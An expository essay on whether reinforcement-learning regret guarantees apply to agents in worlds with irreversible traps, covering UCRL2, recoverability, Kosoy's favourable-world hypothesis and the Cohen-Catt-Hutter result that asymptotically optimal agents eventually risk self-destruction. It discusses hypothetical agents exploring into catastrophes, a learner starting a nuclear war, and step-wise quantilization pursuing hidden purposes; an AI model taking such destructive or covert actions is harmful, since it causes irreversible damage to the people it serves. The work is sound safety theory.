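# Whether regret guarantees apply to AI agents deployed in a world with irreversible events

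## What regret guarantees promise and what they assume

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents learning by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. A regret guarantee is a theorem that limits how much less reward such an agent collects while learning than an agent that knew the world from the start. These theorems appeal to anyone arguing that an AI system will behave acceptably once deployed, because they cover the learning period as well as the finished product. But some real-world errors are permanent, and as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error.

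### A robot in a corridor

The usual setting for these theorems is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of the agent's world made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action.

For example, a delivery robot might work in a corridor ten cells long, with a mail room at one end and a desk at the other. A state is the robot's cell plus whether it holds a parcel, so there are twenty states. The robot's four actions are left, right, pick up and put down. Picking up works only in the mail room and putting down only at the desk. Each delivery earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The best routine takes twenty steps per parcel (nine cells out, nine back, one step to pick up and one to put down), so the best achievable average reward, written ρ*, is 0.05 per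 step.

Regret over T steps is what the best routine would have earned minus what the learner did earn:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

The best routine delivers 500 parcels in 10,000 steps. If a new robot delivers 380 because it bumps into walls and tries to pick up parcels that aren't there, its regret is 120. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per step goes to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The name is slightly misleading, because total regret can keep growing forever as long as it grows more slowly than T. If the robot's regret grows in proportion to the square root of T, then after a million steps its total regret has risen from 120 parcels to 1,200, but its regret per step has fallen from 0.012 to 0.0012.

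### Communicating worlds and traps

An MDP is communicating if the agent can get from every state to every other by some policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The corridor is communicating. Its diameter D measures how hard the worst such journey is:

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under policy } \pi\right]$$

D is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. For the corridor, D is 19. In one of the longest journeys, the robot starts in the mail room holding a parcel and ends there without one, so it has to walk nine cells to the desk, put the parcel down and walk back.

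Suppose the corridor also has a side door halfway along that opens onto a staircase, and the robot has a fifth action that takes it through the door. If the robot takes this action, it falls, cannot get up, and earns nothing from then on. The bottom of the stairs is a trap, meaning a state or action after which a substantial part of the attainable long-run value is permanently lost. No policy leads back to the corridor, so D is infinite, and a fallen robot's regret rises by 0.05 every step forever.

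Some irreversible transitions are harmless. If the robot starts in a packing crate that it leaves once and never re-enters, it has lost nothing. "Weakly communicating" MDPs cover cases like this. They consist of a communicating set of states plus some transient ones that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) also allows states that the agent can never reach. But it assumes that the agent can get back to its starting state from any state it can reach, so despite its title it doesn't cover traps such as a staircase that the robot can't climb back up.

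Much of the literature uses "ergodic" to mean communicating. In the strict sense, an MDP is ergodic if every policy eventually reaches every state. The corridor is not ergodic even without the stairs, because a robot that only moves left may never reach the desk. Yet Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP ergodic if a suitable policy leads from any state to any other, which is the definition of communicating. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines "ergodic" strictly but introduces the best-known bound for communicating MDPs as a bound for ergodic ones. He also uses "weakly communicating" for what most papers on regret call communicating. A reader who sees a guarantee "for ergodic environments" therefore has to check which property the proof requires. It is usually the weaker one, communicating, which is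 usually enough to exclude traps.

### The UCRL2 bound

That best-known bound comes from Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, UCRL2, counts how often it has tried each action in each state and uses the counts to work out which MDPs are still plausible. It picks the plausible MDP with the highest achievable average reward and follows the best policy for it. This approach is called "optimism in the face of uncertainty". The algorithm recalculates once some state-action pair has occurred as often under the current policy as in all the time before it.

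Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every starting state and every T greater than 1,

$$\text{Regret}(T) \;\le\; 34\, D\, S \sqrt{A\, T \log(T/\delta)}$$

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions in each state, D the diameter, T the number of steps, and δ the chance of failure the user is willing to accept. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm requires S and A as inputs but not D. The right-hand side grows roughly with √T, so regret per step goes to zero, and UCRL2 is a no-regret algorithm for every communicating MDP.

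D appears in the bound because it limits the reward lost while recovering from a mistake. A poor action may land the learner in a bad part of the world, but the learner can reach a good part in at most D steps on average, and each step forgoes a reward of at most 1. The other factors reflect how much there is to learn, and so how many such mistakes the learner may need to make.

The bound is very loose as a forecast. Jaksch and colleagues also turn it around and give the number of steps after which average regret is sure to be below some ε:

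$$T \;\ge\; 4 \cdot 34^2 \cdot \frac{D^2 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2} \log\left(\frac{34\,DSA}{\delta\varepsilon}\right)$$

For the corridor without its staircase, with δ at 0.05 and ε at 0.01 (a fifth of what the best routine earns), this comes to about 490 trillion steps, or about 16 million years at one step per second. The guarantee has to hold for even the hardest world of that size, and the corridor is not a hard one. The formula is useful mainly for showing how the waiting time scales, especially that it grows with the square of D.

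A better algorithm would not remove the dependence on D. Jaksch and colleagues show that for any algorithm there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D on which expected regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT), provided that S and A are at least 10 and that D and T are large enough. Regret can never exceed T when rewards are at most 1, so an upper bound above T is uninformative. The bound is above T for every T if D is infinite, and for a very long time if D is finite but very large.

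UCRL2 would also lead the robot into the staircase. Until the robot has opened the side door, an MDP in which the door leads to the maximum reward at every step remains plausible. The algorithm follows the best policy for the plausible MDP with the highest reward, so the robot eventually opens the door. The proof relies on this optimism in a communicating world, where trying everything loses only a limited amount of reward because the robot can always walk back.

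Sixteen years of work have improved the regret rates a good deal, but the results still assume a world without traps. Jaksch and colleagues also let the world change a fixed number of times during learning, in which case regret grows as T^(2/3), but they require the diameter to stay at or below D throughout. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) improves the long-run rate to a constant times log T, with the best constant that any reasonable algorithm can have, for all communicating MDPs. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) studies worlds whose transition probabilities the agent knows only to lie in some set, and relies on the weakly communicating condition to make the best policy learnable.

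### Heaven or Hell

A very small example shows that theorists can't drop the assumption without replacing it with something else. Leike gives the example in his thesis and credits it to Marcus Hutter's 2005 work on universal artificial intelligence. Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

An agent faces two buttons and could be in either of two worlds. In World 1, button A leads to Hell, where the reward is 0 forever, and button B leads to Heaven, where it is 1 forever. In World 2 the buttons are swapped. The agent cannot find out which world it is in before it presses a button.

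Suppose the agent presses A with probability p. Over T steps the best policy earns T in either world. The agent's expected regret is then

$$pT \;\text{ in World 1}, \qquad (1-p)\,T \;\text{ in World 2}.$$

The two add up to T, so in at least one of the worlds the agent's regret is T/2 or more. It grows in proportion to T, and the average per step never falls. (Plaut and colleagues get T − 1 where Leike gets T for a wrong press, because they do not count the step on which the agent presses.)

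This argument holds however clever the agent is. After the first press, it knows exactly which world it is in, but it can no longer use that knowledge. Adding a third button that means "wait" and gives no reward doesn't help either, since an agent that waits forever has regret T in both worlds. More generally, Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent can neither neglect an untried action, which might lead to paradise, nor risk taking it, since it might lead to disaster.

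The example rules out a guarantee of sublinear regret across both worlds without a further assumption, so every theorem in this area assumes something more. Agents can still do well in worlds with traps. An agent that happens to press B in World 1 has no regret, and real environments often contain warnings about which actions are dangerous.

### What theorists assume instead

The most common choice is to assume a communicating world, which rules out Hell. Leike uses a more general condition that doesn't require the world to be an MDP. He calls an environment recoverable if an agent that switches to the best policy at step t, whatever it has done before, still gets nearly the value it would have had by following that policy all along. The gap must shrink to zero as t grows. Whether an environment is recoverable depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the agent discounts the future at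 a constant rate, returning to a good state always takes up the same share of the future it cares about, so even a communicating world can fail to be recoverable. Leike addresses this by letting the agent's horizon lengthen with time.

Another option is to return the agent to the start every H steps. In Heaven or Hell, a wrong press then loses the agent at most one episode. It learns which button is which and presses the right one from then on, so its total regret is at most H however long it runs. The reset has to restore everything, including whatever the agent broke. A simulator can do that, but nobody can do it for the customers, database and physical surroundings of an agent deployed outside a test.

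A less obvious way around the problem is to redefine regret by comparing the agent with the best policy *from its present state onwards*, which ignores past errors. Jaksch and colleagues warned about one version of this, which compares the agent with the best policy along the agent's own path. They note that if the discount factor is zero, so that only the next reward counts, an agent that takes the largest immediate reward has zero regret by this measure even if it never reaches the states with good rewards.

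In the Heaven or Hell example, once the agent is in Hell, the reference policy has to start from Hell too. Both earn 0 per step, so the difference between them is 0. Plaut and colleagues object that this measure counts the agent in Hell as a success, because it does as well as anyone could from there.

Leike's results on Thompson sampling show how much a guarantee depends on the choice of measure. A Thompson sampling agent picks a candidate world at random, with probability equal to its current belief in that world, and acts optimally for that world for a while. Leike proves that the agent's value converges, in expectation, to the best value still attainable from its current position. The proof covers every environment in the agent's countable set of candidates, including those with traps. If the agent faces the two buttons with even odds, it goes to Hell half the time. The theorem still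 holds, but the agent's expected regret in the ordinary sense is T/2. To prove sublinear regret for the same agent, Leike must also assume that the world is recoverable.

Most of the well-known regret guarantees assume that mistakes are recoverable. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that authors tend to present this assumption as a harmless technicality, even though it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Their example is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. A smaller body of work allows traps, or mistakes the agent cannot recover from, and gives the agent either prior knowledge of what is dangerous or a mentor to ask.

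The real world, then, is not strictly communicating, but models in applied mathematics are seldom strictly true, and engineers routinely use them. Suppose an algorithm is no-regret in every communicating MDP, and an operator runs it for T steps in a world that contains traps. Is that world close enough to a communicating one for the agent's regret, measured against a policy chosen with knowledge of the traps, to stay a small fraction of T?

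## The case that the world is close enough

People who think regret guarantees apply accept that traps exist but argue that they are rare enough, or visible enough in advance, for learners to do well anyway. The fullest version of the argument comes from Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who wants to use regret bounds to define intelligence and, eventually, to prove that an AI system will act on its users' values. She set out this programme in 2018 and summarised it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023).

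Because of traps, no agent has sublinear regret across all computable environments, so Kosoy's programme needs an assumption that rules out some environments without ruling out ours. One option is to give the agent an advisor who already knows where the traps are. Children learn this way, exploring a great deal while their parents keep them from the worst mistakes. But the parents learned from their own parents, and Kosoy points out that this regress has to end somewhere. Humanity as a whole never had an advisor. Evolution supplied some of the knowledge through DNA, but that leaves open how evolution avoided the traps.

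### History as learning in episodes

Kosoy hypothesizes that humanity avoids traps mainly because it lives in a favourable environment and, on some level, knows this. A single person or small group would struggle to lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely coordinate to try the same unusual thing at once. She therefore compares human history, very roughly, to episodic reinforcement learning, with each human life as one episode.

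Suppose a band of foragers lives among twenty kinds of mushroom, five of them deadly. If a different person tastes each kind and the others remember what happened, the band loses five people and can eat the other fifteen kinds for as long as it lasts. A mushroom that is a trap for the person who eats it is therefore a one-off loss for the band.

Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, debated the hypothesis with Kosoy in 2018, objecting that history isn't reinforcement learning because people pass on knowledge by summarising data, building models and talking to each other. Kosoy replied that she meant only that the process satisfies a certain kind of performance guarantee, whatever goes on inside it. That seems right, since regret depends on what the band eats, regardless of how it remembers what it has learned.

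A bigger problem with the comparison is that the surroundings don't reset between episodes. Each human life starts in the world that earlier ones left behind. For the comparison to hold, individuals must be replaceable, and any damage they leave must be small or repairable.

Kosoy remarked that the hypothesis is a bad sign for humanity's chances of surviving AI, though she told Taylor that the remark was very speculative. The hypothesis depends on each actor being weak compared with the whole, and a sufficiently capable AI system might not be weak.

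### Evolution and early science

Kosoy also argues from evolution, which one can view as a learning algorithm that tries out gene sequences. It has run for billions of years, and no sequence it tried has destroyed all life on Earth. She finds this hard to explain unless causing a lot of destruction is difficult.

Taylor answered that most species have gone extinct, and that she would not be satisfied with an outcome in which 99% of humans die, even if the survivors could rebuild. Both of them can be right, because they are measuring different losses. Evolution has never fallen into a trap if what matters is that some life continues, but it falls into traps constantly if what matters is the survival of a particular species. People who deploy an AI agent care about particular people, institutions and ecosystems, so the record of evolution is much less reassuring for them than it first sounds.

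Survivorship bias may also make life's survival weaker evidence for a favourable world than it looks, because nobody is around to observe the worlds where life ended. Suppose that life lasts this long in nearly every favourable world but in only one hostile world in a thousand. Ignoring the bias, survival is evidence of about a thousand to one for a favourable world. On one common way of reasoning, however, survival is no evidence of which kind of world we live in, because every observer would see a surviving world in either case.

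A disaster that killed half of all living things would still leave observers behind, and so would an experiment that destroyed a city. If the world were full of easily triggered catastrophes of every size, people should have seen many of the survivable ones. They have seen few, which is evidence for Kosoy's view. This evidence doesn't cover dangers that have no smaller version, such as a reaction that either fizzles out or spreads everywhere.

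Kosoy's argument from early science is less vulnerable to survivorship bias for this reason. When scientists first experimented with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions, they arguably did not know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world. They went ahead anyway, and had few other ways to find out. As far as Kosoy knows, nobody seriously worried that a physics experiment might destroy the world until the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, except perhaps when Edward Teller suggested during the Manhattan Project that an atomic bomb might set off fusion throughout the atmosphere. In both cases people already knew enough to name a specific danger.

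The early experimenters may not have realized that lightning and fire had long been producing similar conditions on a much larger scale. The experimenters' good record is therefore evidence that it is safe to do roughly what nature already does, but weaker evidence that it is safe to create conditions that have never occurred before.

### Bayesian paranoia

Kosoy next argues that an agent needs some optimism. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and chooses the action with the best expected result. Suppose its prior makes it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to Hell. It will never lift the arm, so it will never learn that doing so is harmless. Kosoy calls this "Bayesian paranoia". Such hypotheses can be quite simple, so a prior that favours simple worlds does not eliminate them.

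The delivery robot from the corridor shows what paranoia costs. Its best known routine takes twenty steps per parcel and earns 0.05 per step. It now finds a new door, which might lead to a shortcut that cuts the round trip to sixteen steps and raises its earnings to 0.0625. The robot believes with probability *p* that the door leads to the staircase instead, where it would earn nothing ever again. Over a long enough run, opening the door is worthwhile only if

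$$(1-p)\times 0.0625 > 0.05, \qquad \text{that is, if } p < 0.2.$$

If the robot starts with *p* at 0.25, it never opens the door. If the door leads to the shortcut, the robot then loses 0.0125 parcels per step forever, or 125 parcels in every 10,000 steps. Its regret grows in proportion to T, as it would after a fall, though only a quarter as fast. Excessive caution, like a trap, can therefore break a no-regret guarantee.

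This is a good argument against refusing every untested action, but it provides no evidence that such actions are generally safe. Kosoy also claims that a degree of optimism is part of what people mean by rationality, and that such optimism has a good track record. The track record she cites is the history of early experiments, so it adds little to the argument from early science.

She also sketched how to build the optimism into a prior. The construction starts with a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable world and more to the simpler ones. It then shifts weight towards worlds where an agent acting almost optimally under the shifted prior would have little regret. This definition is circular, so the prior has to be a fixed point. Kosoy compares it to an equilibrium in a cooperative game where one player picks the world, the other picks the policy, and both want low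 regret. One parameter sets how learnable the agent assumes the world is, and another sets how much slack it expects, meaning how much it can err or explore at random and still learn.

Taylor thought this was a hack. An agent with such a prior expects things to go well for it in general, without any account of the specific ways the world is forgiving. She compared it to assuming that things magically end up lower than expected, instead of having a theory of gravity.

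### Why most damage stays small

Taylor then offered some of the missing theory herself by listing features of the universe that make many traps avoidable. One is locality, meaning that things mostly affect what is near them. *How Causes Work*, a section of Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, makes the same point about a toy block. The block keeps its shape when someone moves it because its atoms pull hard on their neighbours, which is possible only in a universe where distant things affect each other much less than near ones. Locality also makes consequences easier to predict, because an agent can work out most of an action's effects without knowing the state of the whole world.

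Another feature is that the effects of most actions dissipate into heat and noise. Having many agents also helps, because if one fails, the others can carry on and repair what it broke.

Computers are an obvious exception, because a very small change in one can have large and predictable effects far away. Taylor answered that such systems rarely arise by accident and that someone usually builds and maintains them, so at least some agents can understand the important things about how they work. Kosoy liked the idea but wasn't sure how to formalise it or whether it was justified. This doubt matters for deployed agents because they act mostly through computers. If an agent's command deletes a database on another continent, the effect doesn't weaken with distance or fade with time, so the protection has to come from the people who understand the database and keep copies of it.

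### Effective reversibility

Kosoy described locality, dissipation and the presence of many agents as special cases of a broader condition. She suggested that the environment is "effectively reversible" for the human species as a whole, as long as nobody applies too much optimisation power.

The word "effectively" is needed because physics on the human scale is not reversible. The second law of thermodynamics says that the total disorder of a closed system does not decrease, so nobody can return the whole universe to an earlier state. But the Earth is not a closed system. It receives a steady supply of usable energy from the sun, and people and other organisms can use that energy to restore order locally, for example by rebuilding houses and regrowing crops. This leaves the universe as a whole more disordered, but that hardly matters to the people who use the houses and crops.

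Kosoy also suggested relaxing the condition to allow irreversible damage if it is local and there is plenty of space. Suppose an agent can work at 10,000 equally good sites simultaneously, and it permanently ruins 50 of them before it learns what to avoid. From then on it earns 0.5% less than it could have. Strictly speaking, this agent does not meet the no-regret standard, because its average regret never falls below 0.5% of the best achievable reward. An operator who asks only for "close enough" could accept this small loss, provided the agent ruins no more than those 50 sites.

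The limit on optimisation power is harder to satisfy. Kosoy thought it probably meant a limit on how far an agent's behaviour diverges from some baseline policy, perhaps combined with a limit on its computing power. Here is a simple version. Suppose that every possible course of events over some period is at most *k* times as likely under the new policy as under the baseline. Then the chance of falling into a trap is also at most *k* times as high:

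$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{trap}) \;\le\; k \, P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{trap}).$$

If the baseline's chance is 1 in 100,000 and *k* is 100, the new policy's chance is at most 1 in 1,000.

But small deviations compound, so an agent can stay close to ordinary behaviour at every step and still end up far outside the range where that behaviour is known to be safe. If it can make each favoured action up to twice as likely as the baseline does, then over twenty steps it can make some sequences of actions about a million times as likely. The probability bound is then above 1, so it rules nothing out. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* raises a similar worry about quantilization, a method that picks at random from the better-rated portion of what a human might do. The commenter thinks quantilization is safe when it amounts to imitating a slightly lucky human, but that repeating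 it at every step could produce a system that pursues its own purposes through actions that each look human.

### Recoverability asks for less than a way back

Taylor objected that a ban on traps would exclude every world in which the second law of thermodynamics holds, since such a world cannot return from a high-entropy state to a low-entropy one. Kosoy answered that she defines a trap as an action that loses long-run value in expectation or, for an agent that looks only a fixed distance ahead, a substantial fraction of the value. Under this definition, leading to the heat death of the universe does not make an action a trap if no action can avoid it.

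Leike's recoverability condition also allows for some permanent changes. Suppose the robot smashes a lamp in the corridor, nobody can restore that exact lamp, and the robot delivers parcels just as well in the dark. This world is not communicating, because no policy leads back to a state in which the lamp is whole. It is still recoverable, because the robot can earn as much reward as before. A regret guarantee that requires only recoverability therefore holds despite a great deal of ordinary wear and tear.

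Assuming that mistakes are recoverable is also more reasonable for agents that run for a long time and plan far ahead, since most losses that look permanent over a week are temporary over a decade. If repairing a mistake takes 100 steps during which the agent earns nothing, an agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead loses 10% of the reward within its horizon, and one that looks 100,000 steps ahead loses 0.1%. This is the best technical reason for making the usual assumption about long-lived agents.

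However, Leike's definition requires that the agent can recover whatever it has done before. A world with a single reachable staircase doesn't meet this definition, even if the agent would stumble into the staircase only once in a billion steps. Replacing "communicating" with "recoverable" deals with entropy and broken lamps, but not with traps that are real but rare.

### Learning in layers

Kosoy's layered version of the hypothesis does allow for real traps. It requires only that learners can find out about each trap before they are in a position to fall into it. Suppose there is a series of learning algorithms A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, each more powerful than the last. The world is favourable if it meets these conditions:

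1. A₀ falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀ per step.
2. If A₀ runs for T₀ steps, with ε₀T₀ much less than 1, and A₁ then starts with everything A₀ observed, A₁ falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₁.
3. The same holds for A₂ after A₁, and so on up the series.

The series she suggests runs from evolution to humanity to individuals and small groups, and perhaps to artificial general intelligence. Each learner inherits what the previous one learned and applies more optimisation pressure. In the corridor, the first robot might be so slow that it can always stop at the top of the stairs. It marks the drop on a map, and a faster robot that couldn't have stopped in time uses the map to stay away. This fails if the faster robot can also break through a wall that the slow one couldn't, and there is another drop behind it.

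*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a related arrangement in corporations, multicellular life and pain. A slow method that works directly on real outcomes, such as evolution or a market, constrains faster methods that plan better but may be badly biased. A firm can plan its internal affairs freely, but it goes bankrupt if it plans badly enough. This kind of backstop removes failures after they happen, so it protects the whole only if the other parts survive each failure. Kosoy's layers need more than this, because each learner must have information about the worst dangers before it encounters them.

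The total risk also has to stay small. The chance that some layer falls into a trap is at most

$$\varepsilon_0 T_0 + \varepsilon_1 T_1 + \varepsilon_2 T_2 + \cdots$$

and each term can be small while the sum is large. A hundred layers with an independent 1% risk each would give a 63% chance of at least one fall. An endless series is safe only if the risks shrink fast enough for the sum to stay well below 1, and Kosoy's three conditions do not guarantee this.

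Taylor did not object to research on the layered version, but she expected that our world does not meet its conditions. She pointed to nuclear war and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as dangers people handle by thinking ahead rather than by exploring.

Kosoy herself raised a more basic worry that the favourability assumption may have no content. If it requires only that *some* baseline policy rarely falls into traps, then every learnable class of worlds satisfies it, because the learning algorithm can serve as its own baseline. Similarly, the claim that people will always know enough by the time they face a danger may just restate the claim that the world is learnable. She suggested making the assumption more substantial by restricting the baseline, for instance to policies that need little computation. Naming the baseline in advance would also work, because a claim such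 as "ordinary human behaviour falls into a trap less than once in a given number of years" could turn out to be false.

The number of traps in a world depends on what the reference policy knows. In Heaven or Hell, suppose a fair coin inside the world decides which button leads where. There is now only one world to learn about, and a policy that knows everything about it except how the coin will land earns T/2 on average. An agent that presses a button at random earns the same, so its regret is zero and the world counts as having no trap, even though the agent goes to Hell half the time. Locality and dissipation don't depend on the choice of reference policy, because physicists can check how quickly an effect dies away without considering what any agent has learned.

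## The case that the world is not close enough

Even a rare trap is a serious problem for an exploring agent, because standard exploration algorithms favour states the agent has seldom visited. These include every trap within reach, since an agent that is still working has never been in one. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most physical systems would break before such an algorithm had explored to any reasonable extent.

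They compare this with how people learn. A novice with a radio-controlled helicopter spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts off, then puts it straight back down. The novice tries the controls a little at a time, staying low enough that the helicopter would land safely if someone shut it off. An algorithm that favours unfamiliar states would choose full throttle, because it has tried that least.

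The novice can do this because experience near the ground is evidence about what would happen higher up. Moldovan and Abbeel consider this critical for safety, since an agent has to learn about a dangerous action before taking it. UCRL2 cannot learn about an action before taking it, because it keeps a separate count for each action in each state. The delivery robot, running UCRL2, could walk the corridor for a million steps without learning anything about the side door.

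Knowing that a way back exists is not enough either. In a version of one of their examples, a robot can cross to a platform with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, but it doesn't know which is which. It is certain that some policy would take it home, but if it chooses an exit at random it gets home only half the time, much like the agent in Heaven or Hell.

Moldovan and Abbeel support their claim about "most" physical systems with examples like these, not with a count of systems. The claim is plausible for single machines, but it does less to weaken Kosoy's position, because an engineer can usually build another helicopter. To show that the world as a whole is not close enough, her opponents need cases where nobody can replace what broke, or a reason to think learners will keep finding such cases.

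### Why a nearly true assumption may not be good enough

Engineers can use inexact models because a small error in the model usually causes a small error in the result. For example, an algorithm designed for noise that follows a bell curve tends to do only slightly worse on real noise. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) argues that the assumption of a trap-free world is different because it rules out catastrophic failure. An algorithm that relies on this assumption may therefore fail catastrophically in the real world.

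The share of dangerous actions matters much less than whether the agent will ever take one, as the corridor with the staircase shows. The corridor has twenty states and five actions, and only two of the 100 state-action pairs lead to the stairs: going through the side door with a parcel and going through it without one. But UCRL2 eventually tries the door, and from then on its regret grows in proportion to T.

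### Agents that have to try everything

Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a large class of agents. They consider agents that are "asymptotically optimal", which means that they eventually do as well as anyone could from their current position. Let *h* be everything that has happened before step *t*. Let V^π be the discounted future reward the agent can expect from there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V* be what the best policy could expect from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

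$$V^*(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap only has to go to zero on average over time.

Like other measures that start from the agent's present position, this standard is lower than no-regret, and an agent at the bottom of the stairs meets it. Cohen and colleagues note that agents designed for sublinear regret in trap-free worlds were already well known to fall into traps when there are any. Their result is stronger because it shows that even this lower standard leads agents into traps.

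The theorem needs one assumption about the true world, called "No Heaven". It rules out any course of action whose value approaches 1, so the agent can never secure nearly the maximum reward for nearly all of the future it cares about. This assumption seems safe for the real world.

The conclusion is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. An event is accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about and, each time, following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would succeed with at least a fixed probability ε. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome "incapacitated".

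The proof starts from a childhood worry of one of its three authors, who wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep running tests of this kind.

Suppose an agent has jumped off a certain wall 50 times and gained nothing. There is a computable world that matches its experience exactly, except that the 51st jump earns the maximum reward forever. If the agent never jumps again, it sees the same things in that world as in the true one, so it behaves the same way in both. Under No Heaven its value stays below 1, but the best policy in the other world is to jump, which has a value of exactly 1. The gap between the agent's value and the best value when it stands on the wall doesn't shrink to zero, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal in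 that world. This contradicts the starting assumption.

So the agent must jump a 51st time, and by the same reasoning a 52nd time, and so on forever. This also applies to any computable plan of any length, as long as the situation in which the plan starts keeps coming up. The agent must try every such plan infinitely often.

The rest is short. If one of these plans destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, then after *n* separate attempts

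$$P(\text{the agent survives}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If ε is 1%, an agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. It can avoid eventual destruction only if the opportunities stop. Cohen and colleagues prove nearly the same result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but they restrict "accessible" to opportunities that take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

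The agents this covers include the Thompson sampling agent from Leike's work, BayesExp and Inq. The last two explore when they expect to learn a lot from it. All three have to try everything whether or not No Heaven holds.

### What the theorem leaves open

Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually meets one of these two ends, but they put no limit on how long that takes. An agent can try a plan infinitely often and still try it very rarely. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, and the agent tries it at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The agent would make only twelve attempts in its first trillion steps, and would have an 89% chance of surviving them all. An operator who needs an agent for five years could accept that risk, so the theorem alone doesn't establish what happens over a finite deployment.

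Incapacitation can also be harmless. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. The theorem covers every event, so it also applies to an agent deleting the customer database. If an operator permanently removes the agent's permission to delete anything, that event becomes inaccessible. This satisfies the theorem and keeps the database intact, but it only works for dangers the operator has thought of.

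The most important limit is that many agents are not asymptotically optimal. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent with a universal prior. AIXI may stop exploring once the expected loss from further tests exceeds the expected gain.

Cohen and colleagues work through a small version. One action always yields a reward of 0.5. Another yields nothing until some unknown date and 1 at every step from then on, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. It discounts the future by 10% per step. Trying the second action at the first step and returning to the first action if it fails has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying, so the agent should explore early on. But if it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it then sees only a 1 in 103 chance that the action will ever yield a reward. Another attempt is worth at most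 about 0.46, less than the certain 0.5.

If the second action starts giving reward at step 150, this agent may never find out. It would then lose half of the attainable reward at every later step, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. But it also doesn't keep taking risks like jumping off walls. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to give up exploring in this way, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

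The theorem is therefore a bigger problem for the guarantees than for agents in general. An agent can survive in a dangerous world by not testing some possibilities, but then nobody can prove that it does nearly as well as possible in every world. To keep a guarantee, designers have to rule out worlds where the 51st jump leads to heaven. The usual assumption of a communicating MDP also rules out the staircase, so it doesn't help.

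### Nuclear war and CFCs

In her 2018 debate with Kosoy, Taylor argued that nobody can safely explore the largest real dangers. Avoiding nuclear war takes continual thought, and trial and error would not be enough. Fully exploring humanity's present situation would include starting nuclear wars to test theories about deterrence and nuclear winter. Responding to CFCs required scientific and policy knowledge that nobody is born with or could work out alone in a lifetime. People dealt with both problems by reasoning about them, and Taylor thought the principles of reasoning generalise better than learning theory can prove.

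Kosoy replied that a learner in her sense doesn't have to try everything. An algorithm that samples from its beliefs won't test an action it has already learned is bad. Humanity has learned enough from earlier, safer exploration to know that nuclear war is bad. Her layered hypothesis was meant to describe worlds in which safer exploration keeps revealing which later actions are bad.

Kosoy also thought CFCs were weak evidence for Taylor's side. No small group could easily have used them to destroy humanity and, as far as she knew, people acted only once some of the damage was apparent. She seems right, because people who can see part of the damage and stop before the rest are learning from a mistake they can survive. They would have no such chance in a full-scale nuclear war, and she accepted that risks people must handle correctly on the first try are different.

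Taylor then considered a learner that is nearly sure nuclear war is bad. Suppose it gives a 5% chance to the hypothesis that nuclear war is good, for example because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. A Thompson sampling agent would then start a nuclear war with 5% probability in each period between samples. If nothing it sees in peacetime changes this belief, it will more likely than not start one within 14 periods.

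Kosoy answered that the learner would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first. It starts by keeping the peace, because that suits the more likely hypothesis. This policy would lose value quickly if war were good, but would lose little if war were bad. She suggested that the learner could use this difference to rule out the pro-war hypothesis, or at least give it much less weight. This appears to rely on something like the optimistic prior she sketched in the same debate, which favours worlds where the agent has little regret.

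Her answer gives the right result in this example, but the learner rejects the hypothesis without any evidence against it. The same rule can have terrible results in other cases. Suppose a learner is 95% sure that a new technology is beneficial and gives a 5% chance that it would end civilisation. If its initial policy follows the more likely hypothesis, that policy is to build the technology. The policy loses far more value if the technology is deadly, so the learner discards the hypothesis that it is.

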